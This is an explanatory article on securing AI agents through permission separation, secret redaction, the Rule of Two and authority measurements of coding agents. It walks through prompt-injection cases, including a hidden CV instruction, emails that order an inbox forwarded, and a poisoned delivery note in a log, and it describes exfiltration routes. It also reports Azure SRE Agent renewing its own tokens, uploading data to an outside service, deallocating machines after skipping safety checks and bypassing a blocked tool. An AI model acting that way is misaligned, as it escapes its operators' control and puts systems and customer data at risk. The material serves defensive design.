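# Permission separation and secret redaction in AI agent architectures

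## How an AI agent works and where its permissions and secrets lie

Permission separation and secret redaction are two security measures for AI agents, systems in which a language model reads data, reasons about it and acts through other software. Permission separation gives parts of the agent different rights, so that the part that reads text from strangers cannot change things. Secret redaction removes passwords, keys and similar values from text before a model receives it. Both are designed on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes steer the model, and both place the protection in ordinary software around it.

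### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The program, called the harness, builds the model's input, executes the actions specified in the model's output and keeps the record. Bolin (2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) outlines much the same process for agents in general.

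The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command" or "read this file". The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the context and queries the model again with the longer text. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

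The model only outputs text. The harness, or a tool behind it, carries out actions such as reading a file, sending a message or restarting a service, using whatever rights those programs hold. An agent's permissions therefore lie in the accounts, access tokens and operating-system rights of its software, and a developer can reduce them without changing the model.

Secrets are harder to locate. A secret is a value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password or an API key (a string that identifies a program to an online service). Any tool output may contain one, and the loop then copies it. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, and the harness sends all of it again with every request. If a tool returns a password in the second round, the harness sends it to the model provider again in the third and every later round, until the task ends or the harness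 condenses the conversation to save space. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists other places where copies remain: conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, code the model writes, and error messages. Engineers designed these systems to retain and retrieve text, not to keep it secret. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes a credential vault, so their case for vaults calls for some caution, but the copying itself follows from how the loop works.

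### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the data an agent reads as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies. This is an indirect injection because the candidate never had access to the system and only wrote something it would later read.

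The weakness comes from the way harnesses build a context. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, set it out for an email assistant. Write *p* for the developer's prompt, *d* for the user's request and *e* for the text of an email, with ‖ for joining strings end to end. The user asks for a summary of the latest message, the model calls the tool that reads it, and the model's next input is

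*p* ‖ *d* ‖ *e*

which is a single string. If *e* opens with a pitch for car insurance and closes with an order to send the whole inbox to an outside address, the model may start to emit forwarding calls, one for each message. The harness executes them, since they look like any other tool calls.

Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The fix is a parameterised query, which passes the command and the form's contents separately so that the database engine can never interpret the contents as a command. David C argues that language models have no such fix, because a model has no separate channels for instructions and data and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

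Developers label the parts of a context by wrapping data in delimiters and tagging text with roles such as "user" or "tool". But the labels are part of the model's input, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, even where the tag contradicts it. An earlier paper, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), proposed a way to measure how well models separate the two. The experimenter writes a short instruction that, if followed, puts a recognisable word in the answer, and tests it both among the instructions and inside a block of data, under a prompt that forbids the model to treat data as instructions. The separation score takes the cases where the word appears when the instruction is among the instructions, and gives the share of them in which the word is absent when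 the instruction is in the data. A perfect score is 1.

A filter that removes hostile text before it reaches the model can miss injected text, which need not look hostile. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested this with 8,400 emails in two variants, with the same professional wording except for one clause, which in one variant asserted authority. None contained giveaway phrases like "ignore all instructions". Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for detecting injections, scored 0.59 at telling the variants apart, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

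A developer also cannot have the model disregard every instruction it finds in data, because agents need some of them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing code. The page mentions that the issue depends on another one, so a good agent reads and summarises both. Tool documentation also contains instructions that the agent is meant to follow. A useful instruction differs from an attack in where it came from and how much it changes the task, but the context does not reliably preserve either.

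### Rules in prompts and rules in code

A developer can state a restriction in the context or build it into a program that the model's output has to pass through. Codex does both. It runs shell commands in a sandbox that limits what they can do, and its harness inserts a message into the context describing those limits: which folders the agent may write to, whether it may use the network, and when it should ask the user. The sandbox applies even if the model disregards the message, but it covers only Codex's own shell tool. Other tools, such as those that reach Codex through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside services), run outside the sandbox, and Bolin notes that they must enforce their own guardrails. If such a tool has no check of its own, the only restriction on a forbidden write is an instruction in the context, which the model may disregard.

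Christodorescu and colleagues explain why an instruction to a model is a weak barrier. Security engineers try to make a system's safety depend on a small set of components that behave the same way every time. One example is the no-execute bit, which stops a processor from running the contents of a marked region of memory as a program. Training a model "to never do X" gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and the probability depends on the input. If a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better than this because they adjust their wording after each failure.

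Rules written in the prompt are still worth having. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, concludes that training models to give trusted instructions more weight reduces injection without eliminating it, though most of the evidence comes from standalone models rather than deployed agents. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) recommends the rule "retrieved text is data" but adds that text-level separation is not a complete security boundary. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), most current approaches are best-effort heuristics that nobody can prove to hold. The remaining risk may be tolerable for an agent that can only draft text, but David C advises deterministic safeguards outside the model for one that can change a running system.

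### Older principles of protection

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for computers that many people share. Three of them underlie nearly every safeguard since proposed for AI agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs an auditor has to examine when something goes wrong. For an agent, it means minimising the permission level of each part, which is the set of reads, writes and credentials that part may use. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this is harder than for conventional software, where a developer could list an application's needs in advance. An agent told to comment on one GitLab issue needs write access to one comment box, but if it is then told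 to summarise the issue, it needs no write access. The right permissions are known only once the task is given, and by the second task the context may already contain untrusted text.

Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock requiring two keys is safer than one requiring a single key. Banks use it for safe-deposit boxes. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The term is easily confused with "privilege separation", which means splitting a program into parts with different rights.

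Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder drew two consequences from it: the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier approval. The source is very hard to identify in an agent. The model issues the tool call, but the call may have been prompted by the user or by a web page, and it doesn't record which.

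*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this kind of confusion with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time in the 1970s. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave the compiler permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the debugging output there and the billing information was lost.

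Hardy argued that the compiler served "two masters". It had authority from both the user and its licence, and could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and authorises access to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having that capability.

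An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its owner's mail password has the same problem as the compiler, but the problem is harder to fix. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, since the owner's and the stranger's wishes arrive in the same string. He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken strictly, this means an agent that reads mail from anyone should have no more privileges than a stranger. That is safe, but it rules out much of what people want agents to do unless another part of the system can act.

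### How OpenSSH was split in two

OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, shows how a system can keep its privileges while withholding them from the part that receives untrusted input. Its server originally handled each connection in one process with superuser rights, the highest on a Unix machine. The process needed these rights throughout the connection, for example to sign with the server's private key and to open terminals. It also parsed data from the network, so a bug in the parsing could give a remote attacker control of the entire machine.

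*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) splits the process in two. An unprivileged child handles all network data. It runs under an otherwise unused user identity and sees only an empty directory until the user has logged in. A small privileged parent, the monitor, waits for the child's requests. The two sides do not deserve equal trust, so the line between them is a trust boundary, and requests that cross it need checking. At each stage of the login, the monitor accepts only a short list of request types and shuts down if it receives any other. The child never obtains the private key. When it needs a signature, it asks the monitor, which signs and returns the result.

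After the split, 67.7% of the lines of code, counting outside libraries, ran without privilege and 32.3% ran with it. Provos and colleagues inferred, on the rough assumption that bugs are evenly spread, that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra privilege. The record of past bugs is better evidence. One was an arithmetic overflow in the code that processed packets, and another was a flaw in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found. Both had exposed the superuser account, and both were in code that now ran in the unprivileged child process. Some of the bugs whose damage the split limited were discovered only after it was built. The split required changing only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones, and it slowed an uncompressed login only from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds.

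An attacker who controls the child can still open local network connections or use up the machine's resources. The attacker can also probe the monitor with malformed requests, so the interface has to be narrow. The comparison with agents is imperfect because the monitor can check a request against a fixed table, while an agent's requests come from a task described in ordinary language and can include text from the data it has read. Some designs therefore use one model to read untrusted text and another to choose actions.

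### A failing checkout

Suppose the checkout service of an online shop starts failing, and an engineer asks an operations agent why. The harness gives the model four tools, which search the logs, read the service's configuration, change it, and restart the service. The model first requests the last hour of logs, and the harness appends several hundred lines to the context.

Some of these lines record the service's failed attempts to connect to its database. Each contains the full connection string, including the database's address, a user name and the password. Another line records an order and the delivery note that the customer typed. The note contains an instruction for any AI system that might read the log to send the connection string to an outside address and switch off a payment check. The conn
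ection failures occur because the configuration allows too few simultaneous database connections for the current traffic. The repair is to raise the limit and restart the service.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a precedent for the poisoned log line. A security advisory for OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, covered a case in which headers from the logs of Sentry, an error-tracking service, entered the context word for word. Three more advisories concerned chat-channel metadata, the names of linked resources and file paths. In all four cases, the developers had treated the route into the context as a channel for information and had not considered that someone might write a directive into it. Hostile text can also do harm without containing a directive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that such data can corrupt the arguments of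 a tool call even when the model follows only its user's instructions. Here, a delivery note disguised as a log entry could do this by giving a false connection limit.

Two of the three violations that Saltzer and Schroeder listed are possible in this case. One is the disclosure of a secret, which begins when the log enters the context, before the model has acted, and gets worse if the agent then includes the password in a message or an answer. The other is an unauthorised change, in which the agent edits the configuration or restarts the service on a stranger's instructions, using the same tools that the repair requires. A defence against one does not necessarily prevent the other. An agent with no write access can still repeat the password, and Kenney and colleagues observe that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an authorised but destructive operation.

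## Dividing an agent into parts that observe, reason and act

The checkout agent is risky because one model reads the customer's delivery note and decides when to change the configuration, and one harness executes the tool calls for both. A developer can divide the agent into three parts, each running as a separate process under its own account. The observing part fetches data, the reasoning part works out what is wrong, and the acting part makes the repair. An attacker who takes over one part then gets only that part's rights.

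The observing part is ordinary software. It takes a query, such as a service name and a time range, runs it with a read-only credential, and replaces any secrets it recognises with placeholders before passing the text on. The reasoning part contains the language model. It holds no credentials for the shop's systems and can only request more data, answer the engineer or propose a change. The acting part, or executor, holds the write credential but never receives the log. It accepts proposals only in a fixed form, such as the name of a setting and a number, and only after a policy gate has checked them against fixed rules.

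| Part | What it receives | Permissions and credentials | What it may pass on | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Queries from the reasoning part; raw logs and configuration | A read-only credential for logs and configuration; no other network access | Log lines and settings, with placeholders for secrets | The database password and everything else in the logs; the ability to feed the reasoning part false data |
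| Reasoning | The engineer's request; redacted logs and settings | None on the shop's systems | Queries, proposed changes, answers to the engineer | Influence over the diagnosis and the proposals; any private text that survives redaction |
| Acting | Proposals in a fixed form | A write credential for the connection limit; the right to restart the service | A report of success or failure | The ability to set a ruinous limit or restart the service repeatedly |

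An attacker needs a software bug to take over the observing or acting part, but can steer the reasoning part with persuasive text alone. The reasoning part therefore has the fewest rights, like the OpenSSH process that handles network data, which runs without privileges. It can still make a bad proposal, because the same model reads the delivery note and writes the proposals. Some designs split the reasoning part further, into one model that reads and another that chooses actions.

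### Agents with no internal boundaries

Many people run agents that have none of these divisions. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents such as OpenClaw and Nanobot, which users install on their own computers and which run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. Inside such an agent, data passes through a series of components that build the prompt, parse the model's output, call tools, load add-on skills, write to memory, use the network and check permissions. All of them have the same rights on the host machine, and no internal boundary contains a fault in any of them, so a bug in the parser can expose the shell, the user's files and the stored passwords. The permission check is itself one of these components, and it cannot block a skill's setup code if the skill loader runs that code before the check.

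Zhang and colleagues describe this shared privilege as part of the architecture, but their audit looked for coding flaws and did not measure it. They used 229 of 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw to write search rules for recurring kinds of flaw, then tested the rules on the 217 later ones. With these rules, the code-analysis tool CodeQL found 75.1% of the later flaws, compared with 13.8% with its standard security rules. A second tool, Semgrep, went from 21.7% to 66.8%. Many of the flaws apparently repeat a few kinds of missing check. However, all the advisories came from one project, and a trial on live code produced so many alarms that it required a lot of manual sorting.

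Microsoft began with a similar layout for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. The harness, its credentials and the model-written code were all on the same machine. In an early test, the agent's short-lived access token for GitHub expired. With no attacker involved, the agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to its own disk. Microsoft has since moved the tools and the model-written code into a small virtual machine that has no access to the harness's files.

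### Two tests for dangerous combinations

Splitting an agent into separate processes helps little if one of them still has everything an attacker needs. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) proposes checking for three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use the untrusted content to make it fetch private data and send it out. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, whose tools provided all three. An attacker could file an issue in a public repository, and an agent that read the issue could then open a private repository and publish its contents in a pull request (a proposed code change that others can see).

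Willison's definition of external communication includes loading an image and showing a link for the user to click, because either web address can carry stolen data. Vendors have usually fixed such attacks by blocking the outgoing route. Users who combine tools from different sources have no vendor to do this for them, so he advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to attacks that change something without stealing anything. It labels the properties as follows:

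- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these within a session, which lasts until the agent restarts with a fresh context. A task that needs all three requires supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could give up any one of them. It could read mail only from trusted senders (leaving B and C), work in a test environment with no real data (leaving A and C), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (leaving A and B).

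An agent can also change its capabilities partway through a session. It might browse the web while it can communicate externally, then lose that ability before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the text from the web is still in the agent's context.

Each version of the email assistant lacks something its owner probably wanted. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, writes that the agents people ask for read private data, take in outside material and act, and that pilot projects fail when the restrictions are too tight. He works for Sophos, a security company that sells some of the controls he recommends, but Meta also concedes that some uses people want do not fit its rule. McKerchar notes that the best-known attacks so far are mostly research demonstrations, but he advises assuming that attackers will sometimes control the model and limiting the damage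 with controls outside it. Dividing the agent is one way to follow that advice, since the system keeps all three properties while no single part has them all.

### The tests applied to the checkout

The undivided checkout agent fails the Rule of Two because it reads text from customers (A), has access to production logs and settings (B) and can change the configuration (C). Willison's test gives a less clear answer because none of the agent's four tools sends anything outside the shop. A developer might therefore conclude that the agent is safe, even though text in the delivery note could still cause it to switch off the payment check. The lack of a sending tool is also weak evidence that data cannot leave. Azure SRE Agent once had to interpret a screenshot without a tool for reading images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service it found on the internet. The picture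 was a test image, but a customer's data could have left the same way.

In the divided version, the observing part has A and B. It lacks C as long as its network access is limited to the logs and the configuration. The acting part has B and C, and whether it also has A depends on the form of the proposals it accepts. If it accepts free text, the reasoning part can pass the attacker's words to it. If it accepts only a setting and a number, the attacker can influence the number but cannot insert an instruction. The reasoning part has A and some of B. It cannot change anything itself, but its answers to the engineer count as external communication if the engineer's screen loads images from addresses that the model writes.

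Each part can therefore pass the test while the whole system still has all three properties. A path still runs from the delivery note through the model to the configuration, and Meta's stated aim is to stop an attack from completing that path. This requires a check along the way, such as a policy gate that rejects limits outside a sensible range or the engineer declining the proposal. Counting the properties of each part helps designers find where such a check belongs, but they still have to add it.

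Redaction reduces B for the reasoning part without changing any of its tools. The log search returns the same lines, but with a placeholder for the password in each connection string. The model can still see that connections failed because the service had reached its limit, which is all the repair requires. Without redaction, the password would raise the reasoning part's permission level. A component meant to have read access to some logs would need only a network route to log in to the database, possibly with the right to alter it.

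Some private data remains after redaction, including the order and whatever the customer wrote in the delivery note. The observing part can also remove the password only if it recognises it. In another of Microsoft's incidents, nothing removed the secret. Azure SRE Agent found a credential in a customer's code repository during an investigation, repeated the value in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder that the credential was off limits. This left the secret in two places that nobody would think to check when replacing old credentials. Microsoft is now piloting a filter, so far only internally, that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it.

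### Permission and autonomy

An agent's permissions determine what it may do, while its autonomy determines whether a person has to confirm an action first. The shop could permit the executor to raise the connection limit and still require the engineer to approve each change. If the shop later stops requiring approval, the executor's permissions stay the same, but a single injected proposal can reach production.

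OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. If the engineer must approve configuration changes, the checkout agent can at most propose one, whereas without that requirement it can complete the change itself. OpenAI warns that even when an outgoing message needs approval, sensitive data the agent has already read might still leak through another permitted route. Requiring approval for writes therefore does not replace limits on what the agent can read.

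Graded schemes often limit both an agent's autonomy and its permissions. Azure SRE Agent can read without asking, but it must wait for approval before it changes anything (a limit on autonomy) and cannot delete at all (a limit on permission).

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge et al., 2026) describes a platform for running scientific computations on shared machines. Every agent runs under its user's identity, with that user's token for the job scheduler, and has no privilege that the user lacks. These permissions stay fixed, but the agent's autonomy varies with approval settings, which can make it wait for approval before it writes a file, runs a command or submits a job. Accountability is simple because every job carries a user's name. But the agent has all of that user's rights on the platform, including many that the current task doesn't need, and if the user turns approvals off, injected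 text can make the agent use any of them.

A whole team shares one Azure SRE Agent, so it cannot adopt one person's identity. Microsoft assigns each caller a role (reader, user, operator or administrator), which determines the tools, memory and credentials the agent has when it starts work. The agent may never do more for a caller than that caller could do directly. Otherwise a junior employee could use the agent's rights to exceed their own, as Hardy's user did with the compiler's.

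A single scale of authority levels cannot represent every combination of these limits. One trading agent might handle large orders with approval while another handles small orders without it, and neither has strictly more authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) represents authority as separate dimensions, including the permitted actions, resources, value limits, level of autonomy and required approvals. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, but an $8,000 order has to wait because it lacks a compliance clearance.

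Shajari also wants these limits to change with conditions. If the market becomes more volatile than it was when the agent was tested, the evidence that justified its authority no longer applies. The control system might then lower the order limit, require human approval or restrict the agent to recommendations, even though the agent has not changed. He has tested a prototype only with a simulated broker, so it is unclear how well this would work in an operations team, where the relevant conditions may be harder to list.

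### When a second agent acts as a check

Adding agents does not necessarily divide power. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority replication, where the new agent also gets a power that the first agent already has, from authority separation, where an action requires the new agent's contribution.

Their definition rests on the minimal sufficient coalition, a group whose members can together bring about an outcome and which could no longer do so if any member left. Take a bank that may need to compensate a client, and write *M* for the set of all such groups:

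- If the case handler has no access to payments, *M* = ∅ and nobody in the system can pay.
- If the handler can pay directly, *M* = {{handler}}.
- If the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer has to approve it, *M* = {{handler, reviewer}}.

Suppose the bank adds a second handler who can also pay directly. Then *M* = {{handler}, {second handler}}. The system has more members, but the smallest group that can pay still has one member. An attacker has two targets and needs to compromise only one. Chen and colleagues found this kind of replication in Codex, where helper agents inherit the permissions of the agent that starts them.

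The same reasoning applies to the checkout. If the executor carries out every well-formed proposal, the reasoning part can in effect change the configuration alone, and the division only limits which changes it can make. The division separates authority, and meets Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle, only when a gate or a person can reject a proposal.

Requiring two approvals also helps less if the same trick can obtain both. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate participant, even one that is careless or depends on the first agent. A second model that reads the same delivery note could fall for the same text, and an engineer who approves everything counts as a participant without checking anything.

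*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) divides authority further in a reference model for large organisations. One layer proposes an action, another decides on it and a third issues the authorisation. A separate enforcement point verifies that authorisation before the action takes place. The model is conceptual and Goujon reports no measurements, so how much time and effort these steps add is unknown.

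### Microsoft's argument that restriction is not enough

After running Azure SRE Agent in production for a year, Microsoft concluded that "restriction is only half the answer". A useful agent has to gather evidence, choose among tools and act on what it finds, and the authority to do this also makes it dangerous. If every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system. Microsoft would rather make more actions safe enough to run unattended.

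Most of the remedies it describes nevertheless restrict parts of the system. After the token incident, it moved the harness out of the agent's reach. It responded to the uploaded screenshot by blocking outgoing connections by default, and it uses the filter on tool output to address the memorised credential. Each remedy removes a right or a piece of data from the part that the model controls, and lets the agent work freely with what remains. The experience supports dividing an agent, and the objection applies mainly to blanket approval.

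In the fourth incident, the agent had instructions to deallocate virtual machines, which shuts them down and releases their hardware, but only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. It had the authority to do this, and the approval policy did not cover the path it used. A three-part design would not have helped by itself, because the reasoning part would have sent a well-formed proposal to an executor that had permission to carry it out. A gate could have required the results of all five checks, but only if someone had written that rule beforehand.

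Microsoft proposes a guard outside the agent's reasoning that scores the risk of each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The agent could restart a disposable test machine without approval if the evidence was current, but the same command would wait for a person if other services depended on the machine or a check was missing. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and still requires human approval for every change in production. It gives no failure rates for the agent before or after the redesign, so the case for replacing approvals with a risk score rests for now on the company's judgement. Microsoft also recently found that the agent could use a different execution channel to perform an action that the company had blocked in one tool.

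## Read-only and write access

"Read-only" is an unreliable label because an agent that cannot make a change with one tool may still make it with another, as Microsoft found with Azure SRE Agent. A developer can block writes in four places: the harness's tool list, the operating system, the scope of a credential, and the permissions of the connected system. Each stops some writes and misses others, so two agents described as read-only can differ greatly in what they can change.

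### Four places to block a write

The simplest way to make an agent read-only is to leave tools that can make changes off its tool list. The checkout agent's harness would offer the log search and the tool that reads the configuration, and would contain no code for changing a setting or restarting a service. A delivery note cannot make the harness run a tool that does not exist. But if the tool list is the only control, nothing blocks the side effects of the remaining tools, and a tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything. Harnesses also rely on what a tool's developer declares about it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before it calls an outside tool that is declared destructive, even if the tool is also declared read-only. A tool with a wrong or missing declaration may not trigger the approval request.

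An operating-system sandbox restricts running programs, regardless of the name of the tool that started them. Codex uses Seatbelt on a Mac, and bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, to limit which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. If the sandbox is the only control and leaves the network open, a command can still change other machines. For example, it can delete a cloud database with one request without writing to the local disk. Codex prevents this by turning off network access for commands by default, but tools that run outside the sandbox keep their existing access.

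A credential's scope limits what a remote service will do for its holder. If the observing part of an agent has a token that permits only reading logs, the logging service will refuse its deletion requests even when an attacker controls that part completely. The scope does not restrict actions on the agent's own machine, where changing a file may require no token. It also applies only to that token, so an agent that finds a token with broader permissions in a file can do whatever those permissions allow.

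The system that holds the data can enforce the limit too. A database administrator can create a role, an account with a list of rights, that can read the orders table but not change it. The database checks each statement against those rights, whichever program sent it. This comes closest to Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation, but it covers only the one database. The role cannot prevent the agent from restarting the checkout service, or anyone with an account at the hosting company from deleting the database's disk.

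The observing part of the checkout agent never needs to write anything, so the shop can use all four controls on it with little downside. The choice is harder for an agent that has to run programs to find out what is wrong.

### Reads that change something

Several common operations are hard to classify as reading or writing. A shell command can print a log or erase it, and the program's name alone doesn't show which. Git, the version-control program, can display a project's history, but with certain options it writes to a file or overrides its own settings. Under one of Codex's approval policies, the agent runs only known-safe reads without asking, and OpenAI lists those Git options among the operations that still require approval.

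A web request that only fetches a page can still leak data, because the server that receives it can record the requested address. If injected text causes an agent to fetch an address that ends in a database password, the attacker can read the password in the server's log, even though the agent changed no files or settings. Codex's web search tool reduces this risk by default because it returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of contacting the live site. A developer who needs to give commands network access can restrict them to a list of domains, but this helps only if an attacker can't collect data at any of them, which is doubtful for a site where anyone can open an account.

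Similarly, a database query that looks read-only can have side effects. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, a SELECT statement retrieves rows, but it can also call a function stored in the database that inserts a row or closes another user's connection. A filter that accepts every statement beginning with SELECT would let these calls through. The database can enforce read-only access better because it executes the function, but an administrator still has to check which functions the agent's database role may call and whose rights they run with.

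Even a pure read uses resources. The checkout is failing because it has too few database connections, and every diagnostic query takes up one more.

### What thirteen configurations can do

Chen and colleagues measure outcomes instead of sorting operations into reads and writes. Their list, Agent-599, contains 599 results an agent might bring about, such as deleting a file outside its project folder or reading a credentials file. The rest concern running programs, networks, user accounts, software releases, databases and business records. Each entry specifies the starting conditions and what counts as completion. A deployment counts only if the running application changes, and replacing a credential counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does. A result counts regardless of which tool the agent uses.

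The researchers examined 13 configurations of Codex, Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) and OpenCode (an open-source one). They studied the source code to find how each outcome could occur, and tested operations in controlled environments with synthetic data and credentials. For each outcome, they identified the smallest group of participants that could cause it. A participant can be the assistant, the user, or a second model that reviews requests.

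Write *X* for the whole list, *R* for the outcomes that a configuration can reach at all, and *m*(*x*) for the size of the smallest group that can bring about outcome *x*. Two measures describe the system:

- System authority is the share of the list within reach: *v* = |*R*| / |*X*|.
- Authority separation is the average size of the smallest group, over the outcomes within reach: *m̄* = Σ *m*(*x*) / |*R*|, summed over every *x* in *R*.

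In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the assistant can bring about 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's approval. It cannot bring about the other two. This gives *v* = 597/599 = 0.997 and *m̄* = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467.

| Configuration | One participant | Two | Three | Out of reach | *v* | *m̄* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
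| Codex, Approve for me | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
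| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that the other modes can reach. Its larger effect is to let the assistant bring about 279 outcomes alone, because it removes the sandbox and the reviews. In the two restricted modes, those outcomes require agreement from the user ("Ask for approval") or from a reviewing model called Guardian ("Approve for me").

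OpenCode's Plan mode, meant for planning, restricts the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool. The agent can still reach the same 537 outcomes as in Build, the mode for doing the work, all without the user's involvement. It keeps an unsandboxed shell, which makes most of the other tool restrictions irrelevant, and it can delegate work to helpers that have a shell. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and its agent can reach 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the default mode.

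A third measure is the authority of each participant. For a participant *p*, let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest group in which *p* is needed to bring about outcome *x*. The authority of *p* is the sum of 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) over all outcomes, divided by 599, where an outcome adds nothing if *p* is never needed for it. Codex's assistant scores (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764 when it has to ask and 1 with Full Access. OpenCode's Explore helper, whose job is to look through code, scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini CLI's corresponding helper, Investigator, scores 0.115 because it can only use the built-in reading tools, and it is the only one of the two helpers that is close to read-only.

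Codex runs Guardian under a profile configured as read-only, but Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes that Guardian could bring about alone. Of these, 104 were reads, 27 changed the state of things like shells, terminals and channels between running programs, and three involved login records and operations that need administrator rights. A profile that prevents changes to files can still allow changes to other kinds of state.

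The study also distinguishes request checks, which examine a command before it runs and may send it to a reviewer, from sandboxes, which limit what a running command can reach. The researchers found that agents could obtain some results without triggering the request checks in Codex and OpenCode. In Codex, the agent could delete certain files inside the workspace without a reviewer, but the sandbox still blocked deletions outside it. OpenCode had no sandbox behind its check, so the agent could also act outside the workspace without the user's approval. Chen and colleagues reported the gaps privately to both projects in September 2026 and do not claim that either has confirmed them.

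These numbers measure what an agent can do in particular versions of the software, not how often it does so. A route that the researchers missed would raise *v* or lower *m̄*, so the real systems may be less restricted than the table suggests. Every outcome has equal weight, so reading a harmless file counts as much as deleting a disk. The fall from 552 to 76 in Gemini CLI partly reflects how many entries on the list require a shell, and a list centred on web services might give a different ratio. The OpenCode result is more robust because the two modes match on every outcome, so they would score the same under any weighting.

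### Read-only modes in practice

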